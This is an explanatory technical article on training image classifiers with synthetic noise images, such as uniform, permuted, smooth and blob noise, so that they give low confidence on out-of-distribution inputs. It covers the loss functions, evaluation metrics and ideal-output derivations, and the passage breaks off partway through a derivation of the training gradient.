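# Synthetic noise as training outliers for low-confidence image classifiers

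## What does it mean to teach a classifier low confidence with noise?

Training on noise is a way to lower an image classifier's confidence on images unlike its labelled training images. During training, the classifier learns to pick the right class for ordinary labelled photographs and to give every class the same probability for easily generated synthetic images that show no object, such as random pixels or a photograph with its pixels shuffled. Few people need a classifier to label noise, so the method is useful mainly if the low confidence carries over to real photographs of things outside the trained classes. Such photographs are out-of-distribution (OOD): they come from a different source than the labelled training images, and none of the trained classes is correct for them. Images from the same source as the labelled training images are in-distribution.

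A classifier with ten classes ends in ten numbers, one score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the score of class $k$ for the image $x$, and $K$ is the number of classes. The classifier's confidence is the largest of these probabilities. With ten classes, if "cat" scores 5 and the others score 0, the confidence is $e^5 / (e^5 + 9)$, or about 0.94. If "cat" scores 2 instead, the confidence is about 0.45. If all ten scores are equal, it is 0.1, which is the minimum because the ten probabilities must add up to one. A softmax classifier has no output for "none of these", so the closest it can come is to give every class the same probability.

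Ordinary training does not produce anything like an even split on noise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained a network in the usual way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They then gave it smooth noise, which they made by blurring random or shuffled pixels and stretching the result back to full contrast. The mean maximum confidence (MMC), which is the average confidence over a test set, was 0.825 on this noise, against 0.949 on CIFAR-10's own test photographs. The same thing happened, to varying degrees, with networks for handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10 (CIFAR-100):

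| Normally trained on | MMC on its own test images | MMC on smooth noise | Lowest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.463 | 0.1 |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.720 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.825 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.614 | 0.01 |

The CIFAR-100 result is worse than it looks, because that network gets about a third of its own test images wrong and is correspondingly less confident on its test set. Its lowest possible confidence is also ten times lower than that of a ten-class network. All four networks produced these results even though they used weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is known to reduce overconfidence.

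### Scaling an input without limit

The architecture is part of the reason. Most image networks of this kind use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region the scores follow a linear rule, $f(x) = Vx + a$. If an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, the point $\alpha x$ eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because the regions are convex and finite in number. Each class score then changes at a constant rate, and one class's lead over the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so its softmax probability tends to 1. Hein and colleagues prove this for almost every starting input, on the weak condition that no region's matrix $V$ has two identical rows. Dividing all scores by a fixed "temperature" after training, a common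 remedy for overconfidence, only delays the effect.

This does not hold for all classifiers. The same paper proves the opposite for radial basis function networks, whose scores are sums of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from the data, every bump approaches zero, so the output approaches an even split between the classes.

The theorem does not directly apply to images, though, because scaling an image up without limit takes its pixel values outside the valid range of 0 to 1. Hein and colleagues tested whether the effect persists within that range. They scaled up uniform noise images, in which each pixel value is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, until the normally trained CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence. This took a median factor of 8.1. They then projected the scaled images back into the valid range, and 99.9% of them still received more than 95% confidence.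 These images are unusual, since a factor of 8.1 leaves about 88% of the pixel values at the maximum. The theorem therefore makes high confidence on noise unsurprising but does not imply it, and the 0.825 is an experimental result that could change with another network or kind of noise.

### The training objective

If the trouble cannot be repaired afterwards, the obvious place to intervene is training. The objective has two parts:

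$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[L_{\text{out}}(z)\big]$$

The first part is the standard cross-entropy on $N$ labelled images, where $y_i$ is the correct class of image $x_i$. It is near zero when the correct class gets a probability near 1, and 2.30 when that class gets 0.1. The second part is the average penalty on training outliers $z$, the inputs on which the classifier should learn low confidence. Its weight is $\lambda$.

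Two penalties are in common use. Hein and colleagues take the logarithm of the confidence itself:

$$L_{\text{out}}(z) = \max_k \log p_k(z)$$

With noise as the outliers, they call the procedure confidence enhancing data augmentation, or CEDA. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, use the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, which averages over all the classes instead of looking only at the top one:

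$$L_{\text{out}}(z) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(z)$$

Their outliers are usually real images. For the CIFAR classifiers, they came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures from the web.

Both penalties are smallest at the even split, and they hardly differ for mild overconfidence. In the ten-class example, when one class leads by 5, the CEDA penalty is 2.24 above its minimum and the outlier-exposure penalty is 2.26 above its own. When the lead doubles to 10, the CEDA penalty rises only to 2.30, its upper limit, while the outlier-exposure penalty rises to 6.70. For a noise image with a confidence of 0.825, the CEDA penalty pushes the leading score down with a strength of 0.175 (one minus the confidence), and the outlier-exposure penalty with a strength of 0.725 (the confidence minus one tenth). In principle, CEDA therefore pushes most weakly where the network is most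 overconfident. In practice, this seems not to matter much for noise, since CEDA reduced the MMC on smooth noise to the lowest possible values, 0.100 on all three ten-class datasets and 0.010 on CIFAR-100.

Hein and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$, which in their implementation means one noise image for every labelled image. For a batch of 128 images, the program picks 64 labelled photographs, crops and mirrors them at random as in normal training, and makes 64 noise images. All 128 go through the same network. Suppose the correct class gets a probability of 0.74 on each photograph and the confidence on each noise image is 0.825. The first part of the objective is then 0.30 and the second is −0.19, for a total of 0.11. Backpropagation computes how each weight affects that total, and the optimiser adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. This tends to raise the score of the correct class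 on the photographs, and to lower the highest score and raise the others on the noise images. The noise part falls towards −2.30 during training, so the total can become negative, which is harmless.

Training with noise adds no extra class or separate detector to the network. Users set a confidence threshold and treat any input that falls below it as unknown. For CIFAR-10, the test error was 8.87% both with and without CEDA, but confidence barely changed on three of the four sets of natural OOD images (real images of things outside the trained classes).

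### Rubbish images

The idea is much older than either of these papers. Vasconcelos (1995), in *An Investigation of Feedforward Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Kent, traces it to work by Linden and Kindermann in 1989. They had noticed that a network trained with backpropagation could classify random patterns as confidently as genuine members of its classes, and they proposed training the network to reject such patterns. This became known as negative training. Smieja and Mühlenbein took it up in 1992, using the example of a dog that puts its paw on the drawing board of an unattended handwritten-digit recogniser. According to Vasconcelos, Bromley and Denker (1993) re-used the same method in *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*, published in *Neural Computation*.

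Negative training came in two versions. One added an output for a "rejection" class and assigned the random patterns to it. The other taught the network to keep all its outputs low on those patterns. This was possible because each output unit produced its own value between 0 and 1, and the values did not have to sum to one. Softmax outputs must sum to one, so they cannot all be low, and the network is taught to make them equal instead.

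Vasconcelos also explained the overconfidence in a way that fits well with the later theorem. Backpropagation places boundaries between the training classes because they reduce the error there, but nothing in the error leads it to place boundaries around the classes. The region assigned to each class therefore extends away from the other classes to the edge of the input space. In his experiment with points in a plane, the network rejected only the points between the classes and confidently classified points at the extreme edges of the space.

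His own trial of negative training had lukewarm results. He trained small networks on 1,000 handwritten digits, some of them with random binary patterns as negative examples, and measured how many of 7,800 handwritten letters they rejected. When he required the winning output to lead the others by 0.15, negative training raised the share of rejected letters from 17% to 28%. When he required a lead of 0.65, the share fell from 64% to 60%. These comparisons are a little unfair in both directions, because the share of digits that the network still recognised also changed. In five of his settings that share was similar, at 79% to 81%. Among these, the two without negative training rejected 46% and 48% of the letters, and the three with it rejected 48%, 53% and 56%. That looks like a real but small gain, and by his own account these were the best results he got from the method. The test was hard,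 since no network can tell a handwritten O from a zero. He objected that the method works only to the extent that the random patterns represent the inputs the network should reject.

The two papers of December 2018 revived the idea for modern networks but disagreed about whether to use noise or real images. Hein and colleagues, who cite the other paper as concurrent work, preferred noise because it requires no assumptions about what unknown inputs will look like. Hendrycks and colleagues preferred large and varied collections of real images. They had also tried images distorted with noise as outliers, and reported that the classifier quickly memorised the statistical pattern and detected new OOD examples no better than before. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found closely similar ideas about training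 with outliers under the names "outlier exposure", "background modeling" and "semi-supervised anomaly detection", each considered new in its own field.

### Three measures, one of them with two meanings

Papers on the subject mostly report the same few metrics, which a small invented example can define. Suppose a classifier gives five in-distribution images the confidences 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.50 and 0.30, and five OOD images the confidences 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.15.

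The MMC is the plain average, which is 0.73 for the first group and 0.49 for the second. On OOD images, a lower MMC is better, and the minimum is 1 divided by the number of classes.

The AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random in-distribution image gets a higher confidence than a random OOD image. Of the 25 possible pairs here, 19 are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.76. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving the confidence on every image would lower the MMC on OOD images but leave the AUROC unchanged. A drop in MMC alone therefore does not show that a classifier has become better at spotting unknown things.

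FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the error rate in one group of images when the threshold is set so that 95% of the other group is classified correctly. Papers differ in which group they hold at 95%, so the same scores can give different values of FPR95. The example here has only five images per group, so it uses 80% (four out of five) instead of 95%. Hein and colleagues fix the share of in-distribution images that the classifier accepts. To accept four of the five, the threshold must be 0.50, and the classifier then also accepts three of the five OOD images, an error rate of 60%. Hendrycks and colleagues fix the share of outliers that the classifier catches. To catch four of the five, it must flag everything at 0.70 or below, which includes two of the five in-distribution images, an error rate of 40%.

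The published figures therefore cannot be compared directly. For normally trained CIFAR-10 networks, Hein and colleagues report 0.818 on smooth noise, so a threshold that keeps 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs also accepts 82% of the noise. Hendrycks and colleagues report 34.9%, averaged over their own OOD test sets, so a threshold that catches 95% of the outliers also flags about a third of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Converting one figure into the other requires the full list of scores. The AUROC avoids this problem because it stays the same when the two groups swap roles, but AUROCs from different papers are comparable only when the test images are the same.

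## How is each kind of noise made, and what does it keep of a real image?

Some kinds of noise image have much more in common with photographs than others. If Vasconcelos was right that random patterns must resemble the inputs the classifier should reject, these differences affect how well each kind works.

To a program, a CIFAR image is a grid of 32 by 32 pixels with three values each, for red, green and blue. That makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Five properties are useful for comparing such a grid with a photograph:

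- the average brightness
- the colour histogram, which counts how often each colour occurs, regardless of where
- the correlation of neighbouring pixels, which is 0 if neighbours are unrelated and near 1 if they are almost always alike
- edges, the lines along which brightness or colour changes abruptly
- object parts, such as a wheel or an ear

In photographs, neighbouring pixels mostly belong to the same surface, so their correlation is high.

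### Independent pixels

The simplest recipe, uniform noise, draws each of the image's 3,072 numbers independently and evenly from 0 to 1. The values have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{12}$, or 0.289, and the image looks like coloured static. It keeps nothing of a real image because no photograph goes into it. Uniform noise images also vary much less than photographs do. Averaging 3,072 independent values reduces the standard deviation to 0.005, so about 95% of these images have an average brightness between 0.49 and 0.51, while photographs range from night scenes to snow.

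In a Gaussian noise image, each pixel value comes from a normal distribution centred on 0.5, and the standard deviation sets the contrast. To test classifiers of ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023, *In or Out?*) made synthetic images that included Gaussian noise, picking each noise image's standard deviation at random from seven values between 0.05 and 0.5. At 0.05 the image is plain grey with a faint grain. At 0.5 nearly a third of the draws fall outside the valid range, so the program clips them, setting negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

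Heavy clipping changes the distribution of Gaussian noise. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) tested CIFAR classifiers on Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, clipped to the range 0 to 1. About 62% of the draws fall outside that range, so most values become exactly 0 or exactly 1. The clipped values have a standard deviation of 0.43, and their histogram has tall spikes at both ends instead of a bell in the middle.

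Two-valued noise sets each colour channel of each pixel to 0 or 1 with equal probability, so every pixel is one of eight colours: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan or magenta. Its standard deviation is 0.5, the largest possible for values between 0 and 1. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Bernoulli noise and reserve the name Rademacher noise for the values −1 and 1, which suit classifiers with inputs centred on zero. Bitterwolf and colleagues use the name Rademacher for 0 and 1 as well, so readers can't tell from the name alone which values a paper used.

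In all three kinds, a pixel's value is unrelated to its neighbours' values. Abrupt changes occur everywhere, but they line up into edges only by chance, and only over a few pixels.

### Permuted pixels

Permuted-pixel noise is a photograph whose 1,024 pixels have been shuffled into new positions, with each pixel's three colour values kept together. The average brightness, contrast and colour histogram stay exactly the same. The shuffle removes everything that depends on position, including edges, object parts and the correlation between neighbouring pixels, which drops to −1/1,023, effectively zero.

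Shuffling an image's pixels preserves its colours and any hint they give about the class. A shuffled picture of a ship at sea is mostly blue speckle, and a shuffled handwritten digit is black with scattered white dots. Training the network to assign equal probability to every class on the blue speckle therefore penalises it for answering "ship" based on colour alone. Uniform noise cannot do this because it is never blue overall.

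Shuffling the red, green and blue values separately preserves the histogram of each channel but not the combinations of values within pixels. If an image is half pure red and half pure blue, shuffling whole pixels gives noise that is still half red and half blue. Shuffling each channel separately makes about a quarter of the pixels red, a quarter blue, a quarter magenta (red and blue both at 1) and a quarter black (both at 0). A grey photograph would turn into coloured speckle. Bitterwolf and colleagues keep each pixel's three values together when they shuffle.

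The shuffle also has to be new for each image. A fixed permutation would scramble every photograph in the same way, which only re-encodes the photographs. A fully connected network, whose architecture doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours, could learn to classify the scrambled photographs as accurately as the originals.

### Smooth noise

Hein and colleagues wanted noise with more low-frequency structure, meaning broad patches instead of fine grain. Their recipe for smooth noise, which CEDA uses in training, has four steps:

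1. For half of the images, permute the pixels of a training photograph. For the other half, generate uniform noise.
2. Choose a filter width $\sigma$ between 1.0 and 2.5 pixels.
3. Blur the image with a Gaussian filter of that width, which replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it.
4. Subtract the smallest value in the image from every value, and divide by the difference between the largest and the smallest, so that the image again runs from 0 to 1.

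The last step is necessary because blurring removes most of the contrast. The filter gives a pixel that lies $u$ columns and $v$ rows away the weight

$$w(u,v) = \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\, e^{-(u^2+v^2)/(2\sigma^2)}$$

The weights add up to one, so the average brightness stays the same. The variance of a weighted average of independent values, however, is their common variance times the sum of the squared weights, and replacing that sum with an integral gives

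$$\sum_{u,v} w(u,v)^2 \approx \frac{1}{4\pi\sigma^2}$$

At $\sigma = 1$ the filter cuts the variance to about 1/12.6 of its original value, as a plain average of 12 or 13 pixels would. The standard deviation therefore falls by a factor of $\sqrt{12.6}$, from 0.289 to 0.081. At $\sigma = 2.5$ the filter in effect averages 79 pixels, and the standard deviation falls to 0.033.

Blurring also makes neighbours alike, since two adjacent output pixels are averages of mostly the same input pixels. For two pixels at distance $d$ the correlation becomes

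$$\rho(d) \approx e^{-d^2/(4\sigma^2)}$$

| Filter width $\sigma$ | Standard deviation before rescaling | Correlation of neighbouring pixels | Correlation of pixels 5 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| no filter | 0.289 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.081 | 0.78 | 0.002 |
| 2.5 | 0.033 | 0.96 | 0.37 |

The image therefore consists of spots a few pixels wide at $\sigma = 1$, and of patches that cover a good part of the 32-pixel width at $\sigma = 2.5$. These figures hold away from the border. Near the border, the result depends on how the program fills in the missing neighbours. Filling in zeros, for instance, gives every image a dark rim.

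Without the rescaling, a network could separate the noise from photographs by its low contrast alone. The rescaling applies the same linear function to every value, so it does not change the correlations. How much contrast it restores depends on the largest and smallest values. Blurred noise is roughly normally distributed, so among 3,072 values these two tend to lie about three standard deviations, or a little more, from the mean. Stretching that span to the full range gives a standard deviation of roughly 0.16 at either filter width, which multiplies the contrast by about two at $\sigma = 1$ and by about five at $\sigma = 2.5$.

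Smooth noise has gradients but hardly any edges. After rescaling, the difference between neighbouring values has a standard deviation of about 0.11 at a filter width of $\sigma = 1$ and 0.045 at $\sigma = 2.5$. A dark object against a bright sky easily produces a jump of 0.5 between neighbouring pixels, which in smooth noise would be almost five standard deviations at $\sigma = 1$ and eleven at $\sigma = 2.5$.

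The two halves of the recipe look different. In blurred uniform noise, the three channels are independent and all have a mean of 0.5, so the patches come in all colours. In a blurred permutation, every patch is close to the photograph's average colour. If that average is a sky blue with red at 0.4, green at 0.6 and blue at 0.9, rescaling moves the lowest red value to 0 and the highest blue value to 1, which makes the whole image a more saturated blue. The result keeps the photograph's tint but not its exact histogram or average brightness. If the photograph is grey on average, rescaling instead amplifies the faint differences between patches and makes the image mottled.

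The filter should run over rows and columns only. By default, many filtering routines treat a colour image as a three-dimensional block and also average red with green and blue, which washes out the colours.

### Blobs

Blobs are the only common kind of noise with sharp outlines. Hendrycks and colleagues describe them as "amorphous shapes with definite edges". Bitterwolf and colleagues give the full recipe, which sets each number in the image to 1 with a probability of 70% and otherwise to 0, blurs the image with a $\sigma$ between 1.5 and 4 pixels, and then sets every value below 0.75 to 0.

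After blurring, the values scatter around 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.086 at $\sigma = 1.5$ and 0.032 at $\sigma = 4$, by the same formula as before. A little over a quarter of the values exceed 0.75 at $\sigma = 1.5$, and about 6% do at $\sigma = 4$. The threshold keeps these values and sets the rest to 0, which creates shapes whose edges are jumps of at least 0.75. Each channel is thresholded separately, so the shapes are red, green and blue, with mixed colours where they overlap. The black background covers more than a third of the image at $\sigma = 1.5$ and more than four fifths at $\sigma = 4$.

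Blobs have edges and closed shapes, which smooth noise lacks, but their colours are unlike those of almost any photograph. The filter determines the size of the shapes, and they never combine into anything like an object part.

### The same recipes at ImageNet size

Photographs in ImageNet are often several hundred pixels wide, so a filter of one or two pixels would leave fine grain. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore pick $\sigma$ from six values between 10 and 85 pixels for smooth noise. They make this noise only from uniform noise, and treat blurred permutations as a separate kind.

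Blurring at these widths leaves very little contrast to rescale. The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.008 at $\sigma = 10$ and about 0.001 at $\sigma = 85$, while one step in an 8-bit image file is 0.004. A program that rounds the blurred image to 8 bits before rescaling it would lose the pattern at $\sigma = 85$, so the calculation has to stay in floating-point numbers until after the rescaling.

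The paper has three versions of smooth noise that differ only in the rescaling:

- In plain smooth noise, the smallest value over all channels becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1.
- In "smooth noise+", each channel separately runs from 0 to 1, so red, green and blue all reach both extremes and the colours are stronger.
- In "smooth color", the program draws a random colour and a number between 0.1 and 0.3, and rescales each channel so that 95% of its values lie within that distance of the colour. The image drifts around a single hue.

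The recipe for blurred permutations uses a filter width $\sigma$ of 1 to 8 pixels and has no rescaling step, which makes the images very different from the blurred permutations of Hein and colleagues. At $\sigma = 8$, a typical photograph's standard deviation of 0.25 falls to only 0.009, or about two steps of an 8-bit image. The result looks like a plain surface in the photograph's average colour.

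The table below compares the different kinds. It has no column for object parts, because none of the recipes leaves any.

| Kind of noise | Average brightness | Colour histogram | Correlation of neighbouring pixels | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | always about 0.5 | flat | 0 | none |
| Gaussian | always about 0.5 | bell-shaped, with spikes at 0 and 1 after clipping | 0 | none |
| Two-valued | always about 0.5 | eight colours, equally common | 0 | none |
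| Permuted pixels | kept exactly | kept exactly | about 0 | destroyed |
| Permuted pixels, each channel separately | kept exactly | kept for each channel, colour combinations lost | about 0 | destroyed |
| Smooth noise from uniform noise | around 0.5 | roughly bell-shaped | 0.78 to 0.96 | soft gradients only |
| Smooth noise from permuted pixels | changed by rescaling | tint kept and exaggerated, the rest lost | 0.78 to 0.96 | soft gradients only |
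| Blurred permutations without rescaling | kept | shrunk towards the average colour | 0.78 to almost 1 | faint gradients only |
| Blobs | dark | mostly black, the rest bright | high | sharp, closed outlines |

No kind of noise here has both the colours of a photograph and realistic edges. Permuting a photograph's pixels keeps its colours, and blurring noise makes it as smooth as a photograph. Blurring permuted pixels only partly combines the two, because the blur averages neighbouring pixels and so loses the original colours.

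### Fresh samples, normalisation and resizing

Two programs that follow the same recipe can still train or test a network on different images, partly because one may generate new noise for every batch while the other reuses a fixed set. Hein and colleagues minimise an objective that includes an average over the whole noise distribution, which calls for new samples. For a CIFAR-10 classifier trained for 100 epochs (passes through the 50,000 training images), one new noise image per training image comes to five million noise images, each used once. If the program instead reused a thousand stored noise images, a large network could memorise them, and its low confidence might not extend to other noise of the same kind.

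A fixed set of noise images is useful for testing because everyone measures on the same images. Bitterwolf and colleagues provide one with 400 images of each kind. The test images must not be the ones used in training. Hein and colleagues made their test noise by the same recipe as their training noise, so CEDA's perfect scores on it apply only to that recipe.

Normalisation causes larger differences. Many classifiers do not receive pixel values between 0 and 1. They receive standardised values, from which the program has subtracted the average of the channel and which it has then divided by the channel's standard deviation. For CIFAR-10 these are roughly 0.47 and 0.25. Uniform noise can enter before or after this step:

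- Noise drawn from 0 to 1 and then standardised covers the full range from black to white, as intended.
- Noise drawn from 0 to 1 and fed in directly corresponds to pixel values between 0.47 and 0.72, a pale image with a quarter of the contrast.
- Noise drawn from −1 to 1 and fed in directly corresponds to pixel values between 0.22 and 0.72, with half the contrast.

Hendrycks and colleagues match the noise to the classifier's input range. Their SVHN classifier takes values from 0 to 1 and gets noise made of 0s and 1s, which is black and white in each channel. Their CIFAR classifiers take standardised values and get noise made of −1s and 1s. Used directly as inputs, these correspond to pixel values of about 0.22 and 0.72, so the CIFAR networks receive a much lower-contrast pattern than the SVHN network.

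How well a normally trained network detects noise depends heavily on the kind of noise. For the CIFAR-10 classifier of Hendrycks and colleagues, a threshold that catches 95% of the Gaussian noise also flags 14.4% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 47.6% for two-valued noise. The order is reversed for the CIFAR-100 classifier, with 54.3% for Gaussian noise and 39.0% for two-valued noise. One network is therefore not enough to rank the kinds of noise by difficulty, and a result for one kind may not hold for another.

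Resizing matters mainly for ImageNet. Bitterwolf and colleagues store their noise in the sizes and file formats of real ImageNet photographs, and the classifier's preprocessing then shrinks it, typically to 224 or 384 pixels across. Halving an image's width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels also halves the standard deviation of uniform noise, from 0.289 to 0.144. It halves the standard deviation of permuted pixels too and blends their colours, so the network no longer receives the photograph's exact histogram. Smooth noise with a filter width of 10 pixels or more is almost unchanged. The program has to generate the noise after resizing, at the network's input size, for the network to receive it exactly as the recipe describes.

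## What does the training loss ask for, and where does it ask nothing?

The network trains only on labelled photographs and noise. Because the loss is a sum over these images, we can work out which output would minimize it at any possible image $x$, assuming that the output for each image can be set independently. Real networks can't set each output independently, but training would approach this ideal output with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network.

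The calculation uses two densities, $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ for the labelled photographs and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ for the noise. A CIFAR image $x$ is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and the density of a source at $x$ measures how concentrated its images are near that point. For uniform noise, $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ is 1 at every image with valid pixel values.

### The ideal output under the outlier-exposure penalty

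Let $p(k|x)$ be the true probability that image $x$ belongs to class $k$, and $q_k$ the probability that the network's softmax gives to that class. At $x$, the labelled photographs contribute their cross-entropy with weight $p_{\text{in}}(x)$, and the noise contributes its cross-entropy to the uniform distribution with weight $\lambda p_{\text{out}}(x)$. Together they come to

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \log q_k, \qquad w_k = p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(k|x) + \frac{\lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{K}$$

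Moving a little probability from class $j$ to class $k$ changes this sum in proportion to $w_j/q_j - w_k/q_k$. At the minimum no such move helps, so the ratio $w_k/q_k$ is the same for every class. The weights add up to $p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda p_{\text{out}}(x)$ and the outputs to one, which gives

$$q(k|x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(k|x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

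*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) proves the same result with Lagrange multipliers. The formula is a weighted average of the true class probabilities and the even split. With ten classes, $\lambda = 1$ and an image whose label is certain, the ideal confidence is $(1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55$ where noise and photographs are equally dense. It rises to 0.99 where the noise is a hundred times less dense than the photographs, and falls to 0.11 where it is a hundred times denser.

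Low confidence can therefore have two causes, and the output does not show which one applies. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical classifier that sorts photographs of one-euro coins by issuing country. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the ideal output for a photograph of that side is an even split over the countries. If the training outliers are poker chips, the ideal output for a poker chip is the same even split, even though a poker chip is easy to tell from a coin.

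### The ideal output under CEDA

CEDA's penalty, the logarithm of the confidence, leads to a different ideal. Suppose again that the label is certain, and call the confidence $m$. For any given $m$, the loss is smallest if the correct class is the one that has this top probability. The loss at $x$ is then

$$-p_{\text{in}}(x)\log m + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)\log m = \big(\lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x) - p_{\text{in}}(x)\big)\log m$$

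with $m$ between $1/K$ and 1. Where the bracket is negative, the best value is $m = 1$. Where it is positive, the best value is $m = 1/K$. The ideal output thus jumps from full confidence to none at the point where $\lambda p_{\text{out}}$ overtakes $p_{\text{in}}$, and exactly at that point every confidence gives the same loss.

| Noise density divided by image density | Ideal confidence, outlier-exposure penalty | Ideal confidence, CEDA |
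|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.55 | anything from 0.1 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.1 |

If the label is uncertain, part of the change is gradual. For an image that is a cat with probability 0.9 and a dog with probability 0.1, CEDA's ideal output is 0.8 for cat and 0.2 for dog where the noise is half as dense as the photographs. The two classes tie at 0.5 each when the noise is 0.8 times as dense, and the output drops to an even split over all ten classes once the noise is denser than the photographs.

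These differences matter little because hardly any images fall into the middle row of the table. Suppose that photographs filled a box half as wide as the whole space in each of its 3,072 directions. The box would take up $2^{-3072}$ of the volume, so the density of photographs inside it would average $2^{3072}$, or about $10^{925}$, compared with 1 for uniform noise. Real photographs are probably confined more tightly, since most pixels nearly match their neighbours. Under both penalties, the ideal confidence is therefore essentially 1 for a typical photograph and 0.1 for a typical noise image. The weight $\lambda$ barely affects this ideal. Hein and colleagues set it to 1 and Hendrycks and colleagues to 0.5 for images, which moves CEDA's switch by only a factor of two, compared with a density ratio of about $10^{925}$.

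### Why low confidence on noise need not cost accuracy

Noise and photographs hardly overlap, so a sufficiently flexible network can be unsure about noise and certain about photographs. Hein and colleagues assume in their method that the two sources share practically no images. There are small exceptions, such as a photograph of nearly one colour, which looks much the same after its pixels are shuffled.

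Even where the sources overlap, the outlier-exposure penalty does not change the ideal choice of class. The noise adds the same amount, $\lambda p_{\text{out}}(x)/K$, to every class, which lowers the confidence but keeps the ranking of the classes. Meinke and Hein (2019) make this point about the same formula in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*. With CEDA, however, the ideal output is an exact tie wherever the noise dominates, so it no longer favors any class.

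A real network could still lose accuracy, because it uses the same weights to process noise and photographs, and learning one task could disturb the other. But any such drop would come from the network or the optimiser, since the objective creates almost no conflict between the two tasks.

### Photographs of unknown things

CIFAR-10 has no giraffe class, so the density of labelled photographs is practically zero at a picture of a giraffe. The density of smooth noise is practically zero there too, because smooth noise has no sharp outlines. The formula for the ideal output then divides zero by zero, and the loss is the same whatever the classifier outputs for that picture.

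Uniform noise has density 1 at the giraffe too, so the formula gives a confidence of 0.1 there. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend outliers that cover the whole space because the ideal output is then defined for every input. However, each region counts in the loss only as often as samples land there. A uniform noise image has a chance of about $10^{-925}$ of landing in the half-width box from above, so the five million noise images of a 100-epoch CEDA run would put about $10^{-918}$ images there on average. In practice, no noise image comes near a giraffe, and the network could be fully confident about giraffes without measurably changing the loss. Bitterwolf and colleagues also caution that convergence to the ideal output can be infinitely slow and that training methods have biases of their own.

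In such a region the output depends on how the network generalises from the images it was trained on. *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2022) shows this in two dimensions, with training outliers drawn uniformly from a square that runs from −6 to 6 on both axes. The network's confidence was reasonable near the training data but too high far away, which fits the theorem about scaled inputs. Two dimensions are a favourable case, because a modest number of points can fill the square. In the space of images, nearly all of the region inside the sampling range is empty too.

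An experiment by Bitterwolf and colleagues shows how unpredictable the result can be. They trained a network with one group of outputs for the classes and one extra output that learned to tell the training photographs from outliers, in this case real images from the OpenImages collection. The loss put no penalty at all on the class outputs for outliers. The only influence came through the shared weights. The table gives the FPR95 for class confidence, here the share of OOD images accepted along with 95% of the in-distribution images:

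| Network | Ordinary classifier | Class outputs of the shared network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average over OOD test sets | 53.0% | 29.3% |
| CIFAR-100, average over OOD test sets | 67.6% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-100, uniform noise only | 22.6% | 97.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the class outputs became much better at separating unknown images, although the loss did not directly train them to do so. On CIFAR-100, the average separation hardly changed, and the separation of uniform noise collapsed. A good result on unknown photographs after noise training would likewise be specific to that network, since the objective does not train for it.

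Networks trained on noise images can still give high confidence on images close to them. Hein and colleagues changed each pixel value in noise images by at most 0.3, in whichever direction raised the confidence. Networks trained with CEDA again gave high confidence, although the altered images still showed no structure resembling a photograph.

Meinke and Hein take this decision away from the network by estimating both densities with mixtures of Gaussians and computing the final output from the formula for $q(k|x)$. The ratio of the two densities moves the output towards the even split as the distance from the training data grows, and they can prove what distance is enough. In their main experiments the outlier density comes from real images, so their work supplies the missing guarantee more than it supports the use of noise.

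### The gradient vanishes once the network recognises noise

The training signal has a second limit, which is how long it lasts. In terms of the class scores $f_k$, the outlier-exposure penalty is

$$L_{\text{out}} = \log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k$$

and its derivative with respect to one score is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{out}}}{\partial f_j} = q_j - \frac{1}{K}$$

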